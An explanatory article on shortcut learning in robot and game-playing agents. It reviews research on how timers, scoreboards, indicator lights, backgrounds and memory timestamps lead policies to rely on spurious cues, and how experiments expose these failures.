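# Clocks, Overlays and Fixed Backgrounds as Sources of Shortcut Learning in Embodied AI

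## What counts as a predictable signal, and when is relying on one a mistake?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data, and then makes mistakes when the two no longer occur together. It affects image classifiers, language models and embodied AI, which covers robots and agents acting in simulated worlds. Embodied agents learn largely from camera recordings, and much of what a camera records either never changes or changes by a simple rule.

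Suppose a robot arm is trained in a single kitchen, with a clock above the counter and the same white wall in the background. The camera software prints the date and time in a corner of every image. A person steers the arm by remote control, putting mugs into the sink in the mornings and onto a shelf in the afternoons. Each recording of the camera images and the arm's movements is called a demonstration. After training on a few hundred demonstrations, the arm does both jobs unaided. But if it always does them on the same schedule, nobody watching can tell whether it is following its instructions or the timestamp.

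The arm has learned a policy, a function that turns observations into the next action. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning in which the demonstrator's actions are the correct answers for each observation, and training reduces the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning works without a demonstrator. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and a new observation, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time.

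Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output actions. They build on a network that already handles images and text. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a world model as one that predicts future states or observations, often for a particular action, so that a planner can compare actions before the robot tries any. An encoder can first compress each observation into a latent representation, a short list of numbers, and the world model then predicts the next list rather than an image.

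### Shortcuts in general

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new examples of the same sort, but fails in out-of-distribution tests, which use conditions absent from training. An overfitted rule fails on new examples even when they are of the same sort, while the intended rule works in all three cases. The usual practice of holding back a random part of the data for testing therefore cannot expose a shortcut, however large that part is.

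Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network could have separated them by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. It used position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the answer. Nothing in the training pictures showed that the experimenters intended shape to be the rule. They concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging.

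Two of their other examples are closer to the kitchen case. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach, because they relied partly on the background. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The timestamp in the kitchen could work in the same way, because it identifies the recording session, which in turn reveals the task.

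### Clocks, overlays, backgrounds, and two properties they may have

Predictable signals fall roughly into three groups. The first is clocks and other measures of elapsed time, such as a wall clock, a step counter or the time stamps on a robot's stored memories, so a policy can have access to time with no clock in view. The second is overlays, which are text or graphics on top of the camera or game image, such as a date, a logo, a score or the timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Indicator lights on appliances belong in this group because they are also small, sharp and usually in the same place. The third is fixed backgrounds and camera positions. The groups overlap, since a timestamp in the image is both a clock and an overlay.

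People often confuse two properties of such signals: being informative about the action and being predictable over time. A signal s is informative about the action a if knowing s narrows down what the demonstrator did, meaning that p(a | s) differs from p(a). It is predictable over time if its present value nearly determines its next value s′, meaning that p(s′ | s) puts nearly all its weight on one value.

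A clock can be both predictable and informative about the demonstrator's action, which may be why the two properties are easy to confuse. A wall that looks the same in every recording is perfectly predictable but gives no information about the action, because it looks the same whatever the demonstrator does. Nobody can predict when a smoke alarm's light will come on, but when it does, the demonstrator always reaches for the burner knob.

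| Signal | Informative about the action? | Predictable over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Wall clock, timestamp, step counter | If tasks have regular hours or demonstrations keep a steady pace | Yes, it advances by a fixed rule |
| Logo or watermark | Only if it differs between tasks | Yes, it is constant |
| Score | Often, since it tracks what the agent has achieved | Between events, yes |
| Indicator light | Often, since it prompts an action or results from one | Between switches, yes; the switch itself often not |
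| Background, camera position | Only if it differs between tasks | Yes, while room and camera stay put |

The two properties cause trouble in different kinds of model. In imitation learning, any informative feature lowers the training error, even if it is unrelated to the task, so informative signals are the danger for policies. A world model is trained to predict the next observation, so predictable signals are an easy way to lower its error, even if they have no bearing on any action. The same is true of a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latent representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. The same robot could therefore have a policy that ignores the clock and a world model whose latent representation contains little besides the clock.

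### Two tasks and two walls

For the informative kind of signal, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, supply a notation. They treat an observation x as the product of many factors, among them the instruction, the object and its position, the background and the type of arm. The letter u stands for the factors that determine the right action y, and v for all the others, the nuisance factors. The right action depends on u alone:

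p(y | x) = p(y | u)

A policy π has learned a shortcut when its output depends on v as well, that is, when π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u). The practical test is to hold u fixed, change v, and see whether the action changes. The opportunity arises when u and v are not independent in the training data:

p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v)

In that case v predicts the right action without having any part in determining it, which makes the link between them a spurious correlation.

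Suppose the kitchen robot gets a second workplace, with a tiled wall instead of the white one. Its owner records 100 demonstrations, with every sink demonstration at the white wall and every shelf demonstration at the tiled one. Here u is the instruction and v is the wall.

| Demonstrations | White wall | Tiled wall |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug in the sink" | 50 | 0 |
| "Put the mug on the shelf" | 0 | 50 |

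The probability of sink and white wall together is 0.5, whereas independence would make it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two rules fit the data. One follows the instruction, and the other puts the mug in the sink at the white wall and on the shelf at the tiles. Both are right in all 100 cases and would also be right on 20 further demonstrations from the same sessions. If the pairing were swapped, with 20 trials asking for the shelf at the white wall and 20 asking for the sink at the tiles, the instruction rule would score 40 out of 40 and the wall rule would score 0.

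The score of zero is evidence that the robot followed the wall rule. Tossing a coin would give about 20. A robot that simply couldn't handle the unfamiliar combination would drop some mugs and miss others, while one following the wall rule would deliver every mug to the wrong place. Xing and colleagues therefore measure how far a policy performs the wrong task separately from its success rate. They also observed the effect on a real arm, with two camera positions in place of the two walls. A test that mixed all four combinations equally would make the shortcut harder to detect, because a robot following the wall rule would score 50 per cent and appear half-competent.

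An imperfect correlation can still do harm. If the owner records ten of the 100 demonstrations the other way round, five for each task, the wall rule is still right 90 times. With 25 demonstrations in each of the four cells, u and v are independent and the wall rule is right only half the time. Collecting more demonstrations in only the two original cells does not help, because both rules would still be perfect even with 5,000 in each.

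So the data alone do not determine which rule the policy learns. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the choice to the network's inductive bias, the ways its architecture, data, loss function and optimisation make some rules easier to learn than others. They note that the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A wall that fills half the image is plausibly easier to learn than the difference between two short sentences, though that depends on the model.

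In the original single kitchen, the wall was the same for both tasks, so the robot could not have used it to tell which task to do. If the arm fails in front of different wallpaper, the reason is that the robot has never seen another wall. Changing v changes the robot's behaviour both here and when the wall predicts the task, so only the kind of error distinguishes the two cases.

### When the clock or the room belongs in the decision

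Whether a clock or a wall is a nuisance factor depends on the task, so the same pixels can belong to u under one instruction and to v under another.

*FINDINGDORY* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a benchmark in which a scripted robot moves objects around a simulated home while its camera records. A second agent then receives the recording, with the time of day shown on each frame, and an instruction about "yesterday". Some instructions ask the agent to go to the object it handled at a particular hour and minute, so it should use the displayed time. The models found these tasks easier than questions about the order of events, since they only need to find one frame with the right time. Other instructions ask for an object of a certain colour, for which the displayed time is irrelevant.

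The benchmark similarly supports using place as a signal. One instruction sends the agent to a room it did not visit the day before, and the agent can hardly follow it without recognising rooms by their walls and furniture. A household robot is also right to use the look of the kitchen to locate itself and the sink. The mistake in the two-wall example is using the wall to decide whether the mug goes there. Even that would do no harm in a house where the pairing held, until somebody changed the routine.

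In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that when a task really ends at a fixed moment, the remaining time is part of the state of the world and the agent should receive it as an input. Their simplest example has two states. The agent starts in a safe state, where staying earns nothing. Jumping to the other state earns 1 point, but the agent can't leave it and loses 1 point on every further step. Jumping on the last step therefore yields 1, one step earlier 0, and two steps earlier −1. Without a clock, the agent can't tell the steps before the jump apart, so if it always responds to the same input in the same way, it jumps either immediately or never.

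Pardo and colleagues also describe a behaviour that is right or wrong depending on what the time limit is for. A simulated one-legged hopper that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end of the run to gain extra distance. This makes sense if the aim is to get as far as possible in a fixed time, but it is a mistake if the limit was only a convenience of training and the hopper should keep going, because the hopper falls.

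*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 simulated manipulation tasks that a robot can fail by acting at the wrong moment. Examples include flipping a pancake when the underside is golden, turning off the burner after a pot catches fire, and serving bowls fast enough for the waiter. Time is clearly part of u here, and Zhao and colleagues included the elapsed time in the instruction when training their policies. They also randomised when events such as alarms occur, so that a policy that follows a fixed schedule should fail.

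One of their experiments shows how legitimate use of a clock can turn into a shortcut. They trained π0.5, a VLA model, on 224 demonstrations of laboratory tasks, then replayed training episodes with one change. Across seven tasks that require responding to an event, different lighting left the success rate at 45.7 per cent. Delaying the event cut the rate from 50.0 to 10.5 per cent in the affected episodes, mostly because the robot acted too soon.

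In another task, the robot had to leave a reel of film in a bath for 12 seconds. In the demonstrations, the reel was lifted about 16 seconds into the episode. The policy lifted it at 16.1 seconds on average and succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. When the instruction asked for 15 seconds in the bath, the correct moment moved to 19.0 seconds, but the policy still lifted the reel at 16.1 and failed all ten runs. When the reel entered the bath just 0.6 seconds late, the policy again lifted it too early and failed all ten runs.

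Ten runs per condition on a single simulated task is a small sample, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. The right action depends on the time since the reel went in. The time since the episode began is a nuisance factor, but the two were almost perfectly correlated during training. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, similarly find that elapsed time correlates with progress in steadily paced demonstrations. Removing the clock from the instruction is not an obvious fix, because the robot still has to measure its 12 seconds somehow.

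## What do agents learn from timers, scores and indicator lights in the picture?

The early evidence about on-screen displays comes mostly from video games and dates from 2017 to 2019. Games suited these experiments because researchers can change the screen at will and replay a level exactly. The networks were small, typically with fewer than a million parameters, so the experiments show that the effect can occur but are weak evidence of how often it occurs in today's systems.

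### A timer that stands in for progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the character runs from left to right past obstacles. They rewarded the agents for how far the character moved to the right, trained them until they reached a reward of 5,000, and tested them on 11 new levels.

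Song and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how strongly it affects the network's output, to see what the agents were using. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose by about 10 per cent, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably not noise.

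Because the game is deterministic, the same button presses always lead to the same place at the same moment, so a timer can replace a view of the level. If an agent's routine always brings it to a pit after 12 seconds, "jump at the pit" and "jump at 12 seconds" lead to the same action. In a new level the pit is somewhere else, and only the rule about the pit still works. The scoreboard does not show which level is being played, so the agent that saw only the scoreboard must have found a routine that worked on many levels, or told them apart by details such as the score.

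Covering the scoreboard only partly solved the problem. Test rewards remained far below 5,000, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the test runs began at various points in the levels. The clouds and textures were still visible, and they also track progress because the background slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

Song and colleagues describe the general situation with a formula for what the agent sees in level θ when the game is in state s:

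φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f(s) is the part that has the same meaning in every level, such as the character, the monsters and the items. The part g_θ(s) also depends on the state, but in a way specific to each level, and h combines the two into one image. The timer runs at the same speed in every level, but its reading when the pit arrives depends on the level. The functions f and g correspond to u and v in the notation used for the two walls.

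A small example shows why training does not stop the agent from using g. Let the state be a single number s and the right action 2s. The agent sees f = s and, in the only training level, g = s as well. It outputs k₁f + k₂g, so any two weights that add up to 2 give the right action. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally and stops at k₁ = k₂ = 1. If g = −s in the next level, the agent outputs s − s = 0 whatever the state. If it had trained on both levels, only k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 0 would have fit.

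Song and colleagues studied a larger linear version with 100 useful dimensions and 1,000 level-specific ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific dimensions. Adding layers narrowed the gap, even though stacked linear layers can express only what a single layer can. They also proved that, in the simplest case of one time step, gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part.

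Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, adopted this account with one change. They treat all the levels as one decision problem that the agent has only partly seen, so the failure is ordinary overfitting. To reduce it, they randomly swap neighbouring positions in the network's internal feature maps during training. This improved results on new levels of Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels.

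### Hint pixels, and how far to trust a saliency map

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) put the expert's action directly on the screen, whereas a timer reveals it only indirectly. The expert was a strong Atari agent, and they encoded its most likely action in a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's actions from these frames. A control group trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

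To make a saliency map, Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch of the frame and measured how much the network's output changed:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original frame, I′ is the frame blurred around position (i, j), and π gives the network's raw scores for the possible actions. Repeating this calculation across the frame produces the map. In all three games, the maps clearly distinguished the control agents from those that had learned from real hints.

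The maps also helped non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 15 chose the agent that relied on hints and 11 chose the control. After seeing the maps, 8 chose the agent that relied on hints and 18 chose the control.

This was a favourable case because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where to look. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined cases where researchers don't know in advance what the agent relies on. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with any further experimental support.

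Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests, one of which concerned a displayed score. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent had memorised which move goes with which score, which is possible in a deterministic game. They changed the displayed score in four ways while the game otherwise continued as usual:

- resetting it to zero every few steps
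- replacing it every few steps with a random number between 1 and 200
- freezing it at one value
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because it died earlier, and the drop was clearest when the score jumped around. Yet the score remained about as salient as before. Across the tests, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of these correlations was statistically significant.

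So the map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but not how the agent used the score or how much depended on it. The intervention also leaves some doubt. The agent had presumably never seen a score of 3,000 at the start of a game, so the unfamiliar display may have caused it to fail. The random scores between 1 and 200 are a better test of a memorised table, since many of those values would have been familiar and only their pairing with the position in the maze was wrong.

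Atrey and colleagues also object to the blurring itself, because it creates images that the game could never produce, and a network's output on such images may reveal little about its normal behaviour. They prefer to change the game's state and have the game render the new image.

By this standard, the Sonic evidence is better than a saliency map alone, but it is incomplete. Training agents on the scoreboard alone showed that the scoreboard contains enough information to reach the training reward, but an agent that sees the whole screen might not use it. Covering the scoreboard during training gave stronger evidence, because it changed how well the agents did on new levels. The most direct test would take a trained agent and change only the timer reading it sees, to another value it saw in training.

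### The brake light

An indicator light can mislead an agent when the agent's own action switches it on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical driving policies that learn from the same human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both have low training error, but only the policy that can't see the dashboard drives well.

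Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames and contains ten stops for pedestrians, each lasting 20 frames. In every frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop and in the first frame after it. That makes 20 mistakes, so the rule is right in 98 per cent of frames.

When the policy drives, the light is off, so the policy does not brake, even when a pedestrian steps into the road. It misses all ten stops. In the recordings, the driver's reaction to the pedestrian switched the light on. Now only the policy's own braking can switch it on, and the policy brakes only when the light is already on.

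De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, meaning that the policy fails because it treats the wrong parts of the observation as causes of the expert's action. The light is an effect of braking, and it predicts the driver's next action because both depend on what happened a moment before, when the driver saw the pedestrian and pressed the pedal.

An intervention can show whether the light causes braking or only results from it. In the example, the driver brakes in 190 of the 200 frames in which the light is on, so p(brake | light on) = 0.95. If somebody switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake as often as usual, so p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.20. The "do" means that somebody set the value from outside. A policy that must handle the effects of its own actions needs the second kind of probability, but ordinary imitation learning estimates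 the first.

The same thing could happen to the kitchen robot if its gripper had a light that came on when it closed. A policy that closes the gripper only when the light is on would never pick up a mug.

### What happened when the past action was visible

De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task had two versions, with the same networks and demonstrations. In one version of each Atari game, a small white digit in the lower left of the screen showed the previous action, while the other version left the screen unchanged. For MountainCar and Hopper, one version included the previous action as an extra number in the input, and the other replaced that number with random noise.

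Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in play.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The extra information in those experiments was the car's own past positions.

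| | With motion history | Without motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favour the policy with less information, while the prediction error favours the other one.

Extra information can make a policy worse, even though the network could learn to give it no weight. Training rewards accuracy on the expert's recordings, where the light or the digit does help. Those recordings contain no examples in which the policy's own mistakes determine the light. A developer who chose between the two driving policies by prediction error would pick the worse driver.

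### Testing many possible causes

De Haan and colleagues measured mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, in MountainCar demonstrations and found that it did not separate the misleading input from the true causes. The misleading input, the previous action, carried 0.654 bits about the expert's current action. The two true causes carried 0.707 and 0.377 bits, so the previous action looked more useful than one of them. After allowing for the previous state and action, all three values fell below 0.03 bits. In a deterministic task, the previous state and action determine the current state, so even a true cause seems to add nothing.

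Their remedy is therefore to experiment. A separate network first compresses each Atari image into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with one factor of the scene in each. Each candidate causal graph specifies which of these numbers cause the expert's action, so n numbers give 2ⁿ possible graphs, or more than a billion for n = 30.

Training a billion policies is out of the question, so de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act under any of the graphs:

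action = f(x ⊙ G, G)

Here x is the list of numbers and G is a list of ones and zeros of the same length. Multiplying them entry by entry (⊙) zeroes out the numbers marked irrelevant in the graph. The network also receives G, which shows which numbers are missing. G changes at random during training.

To find a good G, the agent next plays each episode with one graph and records the total reward. A linear regression over many episodes estimates how much each number contributes to the reward, and the agent increasingly tries graphs that seem promising. If an expert is available, the agent can instead ask what the expert would do in situations where the graphs lead to the most different actions.

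On MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct causes within tens of episodes of play. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a policy that used the same compression but had never seen the digit, and it also helped on Enduro. In Pong, it kept the compressed numbers that controlled the ball and paddles and rejected those that controlled the digit. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games.

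The method depends heavily on the compression. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with test episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A real kitchen would be much harder to divide into separate factors than a Pong screen. The method also needs either a reward or an expert who can answer questions. De Haan and colleagues tested it only on tasks to which they had added the misleading signal themselves.

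### What later work has confirmed and revised

Developers of game-playing models have since run into the same problem without deliberately creating it. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recordings of people playing many games. Players often hold a key down for several frames, so copying the previous action is usually right. The model did well on recorded data but played poorly until its developers hid the past actions from it.

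*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up by Yue, Salia and colleagues, suggests that scale reduces the problem. They built a toy version of the brake-light problem with an obstacle signal, a light and three noise signals, and found that deeper networks learned sooner to brake for the obstacle. They then trained game-playing models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters that also took past actions as input. To measure reliance on the picture, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the past actions alone and recorded how much the model's output changed. Reliance generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except when there was very little data.

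A plausible reason is that these recordings contain exceptions. Each time a player presses or releases a key, copying the last action gives the wrong answer, and a larger model with more data can learn from those moments. When the correlation is perfect, as with the two kitchen walls, there are no exceptions to learn from. The measure also shows only that a model uses the picture, so it can't distinguish a model that relies on a brake light in the picture from one that relies on the road.

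Some newer robot policies have the opposite weakness, so hiding the past from a policy does not always help. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, often make too little use of past actions. Its training method makes the policy predict its past actions along with the future ones.

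Theorists have also extended the problem to causes that are missing from the data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats the brake light as a special case of a hidden factor that affects both the observations and the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL, which learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's, was not misled by the previous action in Hopper, though it needed about 1,500 episodes. But in the experiments of *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), GAIL and every other method without a causal correction fell to nearly zero success when a hidden factor changed after training. The corrected methods generally kept much more of their performance, although corrected GAIL also failed on the hardest tasks.

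Hint pixels also occur outside the laboratory. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of online gameplay videos in which an overlay shows the player's controller with the pressed buttons lit up. It used the overlay to work out the player's actions, then masked it so that the model could not read them off the screen. The masking was a precaution, so it does not show how much harm the overlay would have done. Other overlays, including live chats and progress trackers, stayed in the videos, and the model still learned to play a wide range of games.

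Simulators can create such hints by accident. To teach a car to recover from mistakes, developers take a real recording and redraw the image as if the car had drifted to one side. The redrawing leaves distortions that depend on how far the car has moved, and that distance determines the right correction. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a network that used these distortions, some of them too subtle for people to see, to choose its path. It scored well in the simulator but drove badly on real roads, where the distortions were absent. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of shortcut at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

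The recent evidence on dashboards is indirect. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier findings that driving planners hardly reacted to badly corrupted images but reacted strongly to a false value for the car's own speed. Vision mattered more in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), where the paths planned by two driving VLA models depended mainly on the images and the car's recent motion, and hardly at all on the models' written reasoning. When researchers inserted reasons for braking hard, turning or accelerating, the path stayed almost the same as long as the model had either the images or the motion history. Both findings involve speed or motion data that the model received separately from the images. A speedometer in the camera image would offer much the same information, but it is only an inference from these cases that a current model would misuse it in the same way.

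## Can a robot mistake elapsed time for progress?

A policy can depend on time even with no clock in view if its memory records when events happened. Zhang and An tested this with a simulated arm on tasks that require counting. In their main task, the arm picks up a cube and places it on a target between one and five times, as instructed, and then presses a button. The scene looks much the same before the second pick as before the third, so the current image does not show how many picks remain. In another task, the arm carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times.

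Both tasks come from the robot memory benchmark in *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a family of VLA models that add different kinds of memory to π0.5. The strongest of these keeps 32 past frames, sampled evenly over the episode so far, and labels each with its time step. There are 20 steps in a second. The stored frames are 10 steps apart after 310 steps and 20 apart after 620. This covers an episode of any length with the same number of frames, but ten seconds of waiting take up as much of the memory as ten seconds of work.

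### Pausing the robot

Zhang and An interrupted the arm with what they call null events, which changed nothing relevant to the task. In some runs the arm held still twice for 5 seconds, and in others it rolled its wrist back and forth for as long. They also tried short stops at random moments, about seven per episode, like those a slow planner or a safety system might cause.

Each interruption had a control in which the arm stopped or fidgeted as before, but the frames from that interval never entered memory and the time stamps did not advance. The table gives successes in 50 episodes.

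| | Picking task | Swinging task |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 47 | 44 |
| Two 5-second pauses | 16 | 10 |
| Same pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |
| Two 5-second wrist fidgets | 16 | 10 |
| Same fidgets, hidden from memory | 46 | 45 |
| Short random stops | 20 | 17 |
| Same stops, hidden from memory | 46 | 45 |

The arm made the same motions in both conditions, so the drops in success must come from what was in the policy's memory. Two runs of the same condition once differed by 8 successes out of 50, but these drops are much larger.

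After pauses, all 34 failures on the picking task and 36 of the 40 on the swinging task were early stops, in which the policy ended the episode before doing enough repetitions. Zhang and An call this failure phantom progress. If the pauses had disrupted the policy more generally, it would also have dropped cubes or done too many repetitions. When the picking task required only one repetition, all 16 episodes still succeeded, because the first opportunity to press the button was also the right one. When it required two or more, none of the 34 episodes with pauses succeeded, whereas 31 did without pauses.

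### One episode, step by step

In uninterrupted episodes, the policy typically pressed the button at step 279 for one repetition, step 424 for two and step 579 for three. A policy that relies on elapsed time could therefore learn to press at about step 579 when instructed to do three repetitions.

Now the arm pauses twice, for 100 steps each time, first after 48 steps of work and again after 160. Both pauses end before the arm finishes its first repetition, so every later chance to press comes 200 steps late.

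| Repetitions done | Usual press time | Press time with two pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 479 |
| 2 | 424 | 624 |
| 3 | 579 | 779 |

After one repetition, the clock is still below 579, so the arm continues. After two, the clock is past 579, so the arm presses the button one repetition too soon. In an episode that Zhang and An show in detail, the policy did this, pressing at almost the same step as it had without the pauses. By then, about ten of its 32 stored frames showed the arm standing still. When Zhang and An hid the pauses from the policy's memory, the arm completed all three repetitions.

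These numbers would also fit a policy that counts the pauses as one repetition, whatever their length. Longer pauses can distinguish the two explanations. Two 15-second pauses add 600 steps, so the clock reads about 879 after one repetition, later than the usual press time even for five repetitions (852). A policy that reads the clock should then stop after one repetition whatever the instruction, while one that counts the pauses as a repetition should stop one repetition short of the target. Zhang and An ran this test on a model they had trained with the same kind of memory. In new episodes that required at least three repetitions, all 29 early presses came after the first repetition.

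### Changing the clock, then removing it

They also left the arm alone and changed only the time stamps. When they multiplied every stamp by 1.5, success on the picking task fell from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early presses. When they halved the stamps, success fell to 24, and 23 of the 26 failures involved extra repetitions. The images were the same throughout, so the policy must have been using the stamps to judge its progress. The evidence from the swinging task is weaker. Slower stamps cut success from 44 to 20, but faster stamps cut it only to 37, which could be chance.

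Removing the stamps did not solve the problem. Zhang and An trained a model without them, and it counted about as well as an otherwise identical model with stamps, succeeding in 42 and 47 episodes on the two tasks. Two 5-second pauses still cut its success to 21 and 14 episodes, and hiding the pauses restored it to 44 and 46. Multiplying the stamps by 1.5 no longer had any effect, so a developer who tested only for sensitivity to the stamps would have missed the problem.

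The pauses still affected this model because their frames filled part of its memory. Replacing those frames with copies of the last frame before the first pause made no clear difference, so their exact content did not matter. Filling the same places with duplicates of working frames, with no pause, did no significant harm, so the loss of some real history was not the cause. Blocks of identical frames were harmful even when the arm had never stopped. Two such frames had no effect on the picking task, but twelve reduced success from 42 to 24. It is still unknown which property of these frames the policy uses.

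### Why the demonstrations teach this

Elapsed time predicts progress well in the training data. Zhang and An built a simple predictor that estimates the number of completed repetitions from the current time step alone. It was right 89 per cent of the time on the picking task and 80 per cent on the swinging task, against 47 and 42 per cent for always guessing the most common number. Dai and colleagues had generated the demonstrations by replaying preset waypoints with a little noise, so a steady pace is to be expected.

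Recordings of people steering real robots can be as regular as simulated demonstrations. In two sets of human demonstrations with three repetitions each, the same predictor was right 92 and 93 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for simulated demonstrations with three repetitions. It was right less often on more varied data, at 62 per cent across three tasks in one collection and 75 per cent in another. Long standstills were rare in the three collections of human demonstrations where Zhang and An counted them, with at most 1.8 per cent of demonstrations containing one of two seconds or more. Some of these datasets may have lost idle frames when their publishers converted them, but robot policies train on the converted versions.

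Such data does little to train a policy to distinguish waiting from working. The timer in *Sonic* was a similar proxy for progress. A policy may even rely more on time as it gets better at its task. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, one model's success on the picking task rose from 28 to 44, but with faster time stamps it stayed between 23 and 27.

### Memories that do not advance with time

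Other policies on the same benchmark fill their memories differently, so comparing them can test the explanation. The next table shows successes out of 50 on the picking task. The pauses lasted 15 seconds each in the first four rows and 5 seconds in the last two.

| What the memory stores | No interruption | Pauses | Fidgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 evenly spaced frames | 47 | 16 | 16 |
| Parts of images that changed | 39 | 30 | 21 |
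| Key frames linked to sub-goals | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Sub-goals in words | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| One entry for every step (LTM-π) | 50 | 7 | 15 |
| Two frames per second (SimpleMemVLA) | 50 | 47 | 38 |

The memory that stores changes in the image records little when the arm is motionless, but it does record a moving wrist, which changes many pixels. Sub-goals such as "pick up the cube for the second time" change only when the robot makes progress, and memories based on them were unaffected. However, the policy that stored sub-goals in words succeeded in only one of 50 episodes on the swinging task, even without interruptions.

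The last two policies come from other research groups and fit the explanation less well. Both add to their memory continually, but on this task pauses ruined one policy's performance and hardly affected the other, SimpleMemVLA. On the swinging task, pauses reduced SimpleMemVLA's success from 48 to 36.

### Two attempted remedies

If the demonstrations contain no pauses, adding some might teach the policy to ignore them. Zhang and An inserted one to three artificial pauses into 80 per cent of the training samples and compared the resulting model with one trained on the same machine without them. In new, uninterrupted episodes, the model trained with pauses succeeded 17 times on the picking task and 20 times on the swinging task, compared with 45 and 44 for the other model. The model trained with pauses could still do a single repetition, but it had mostly lost the ability to count. It also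 coped poorly with pauses on the swinging task, succeeding in 10 episodes compared with the other model's 11.

Fewer and shorter pauses did less harm to counting but gave no clear protection. One possible reason is that the original model relied on time to count and had little else to use without that cue. But Zhang and An suggested this after seeing the results, and they trained each version only once. The experiment therefore does not rule out that some mixture of pauses could work.

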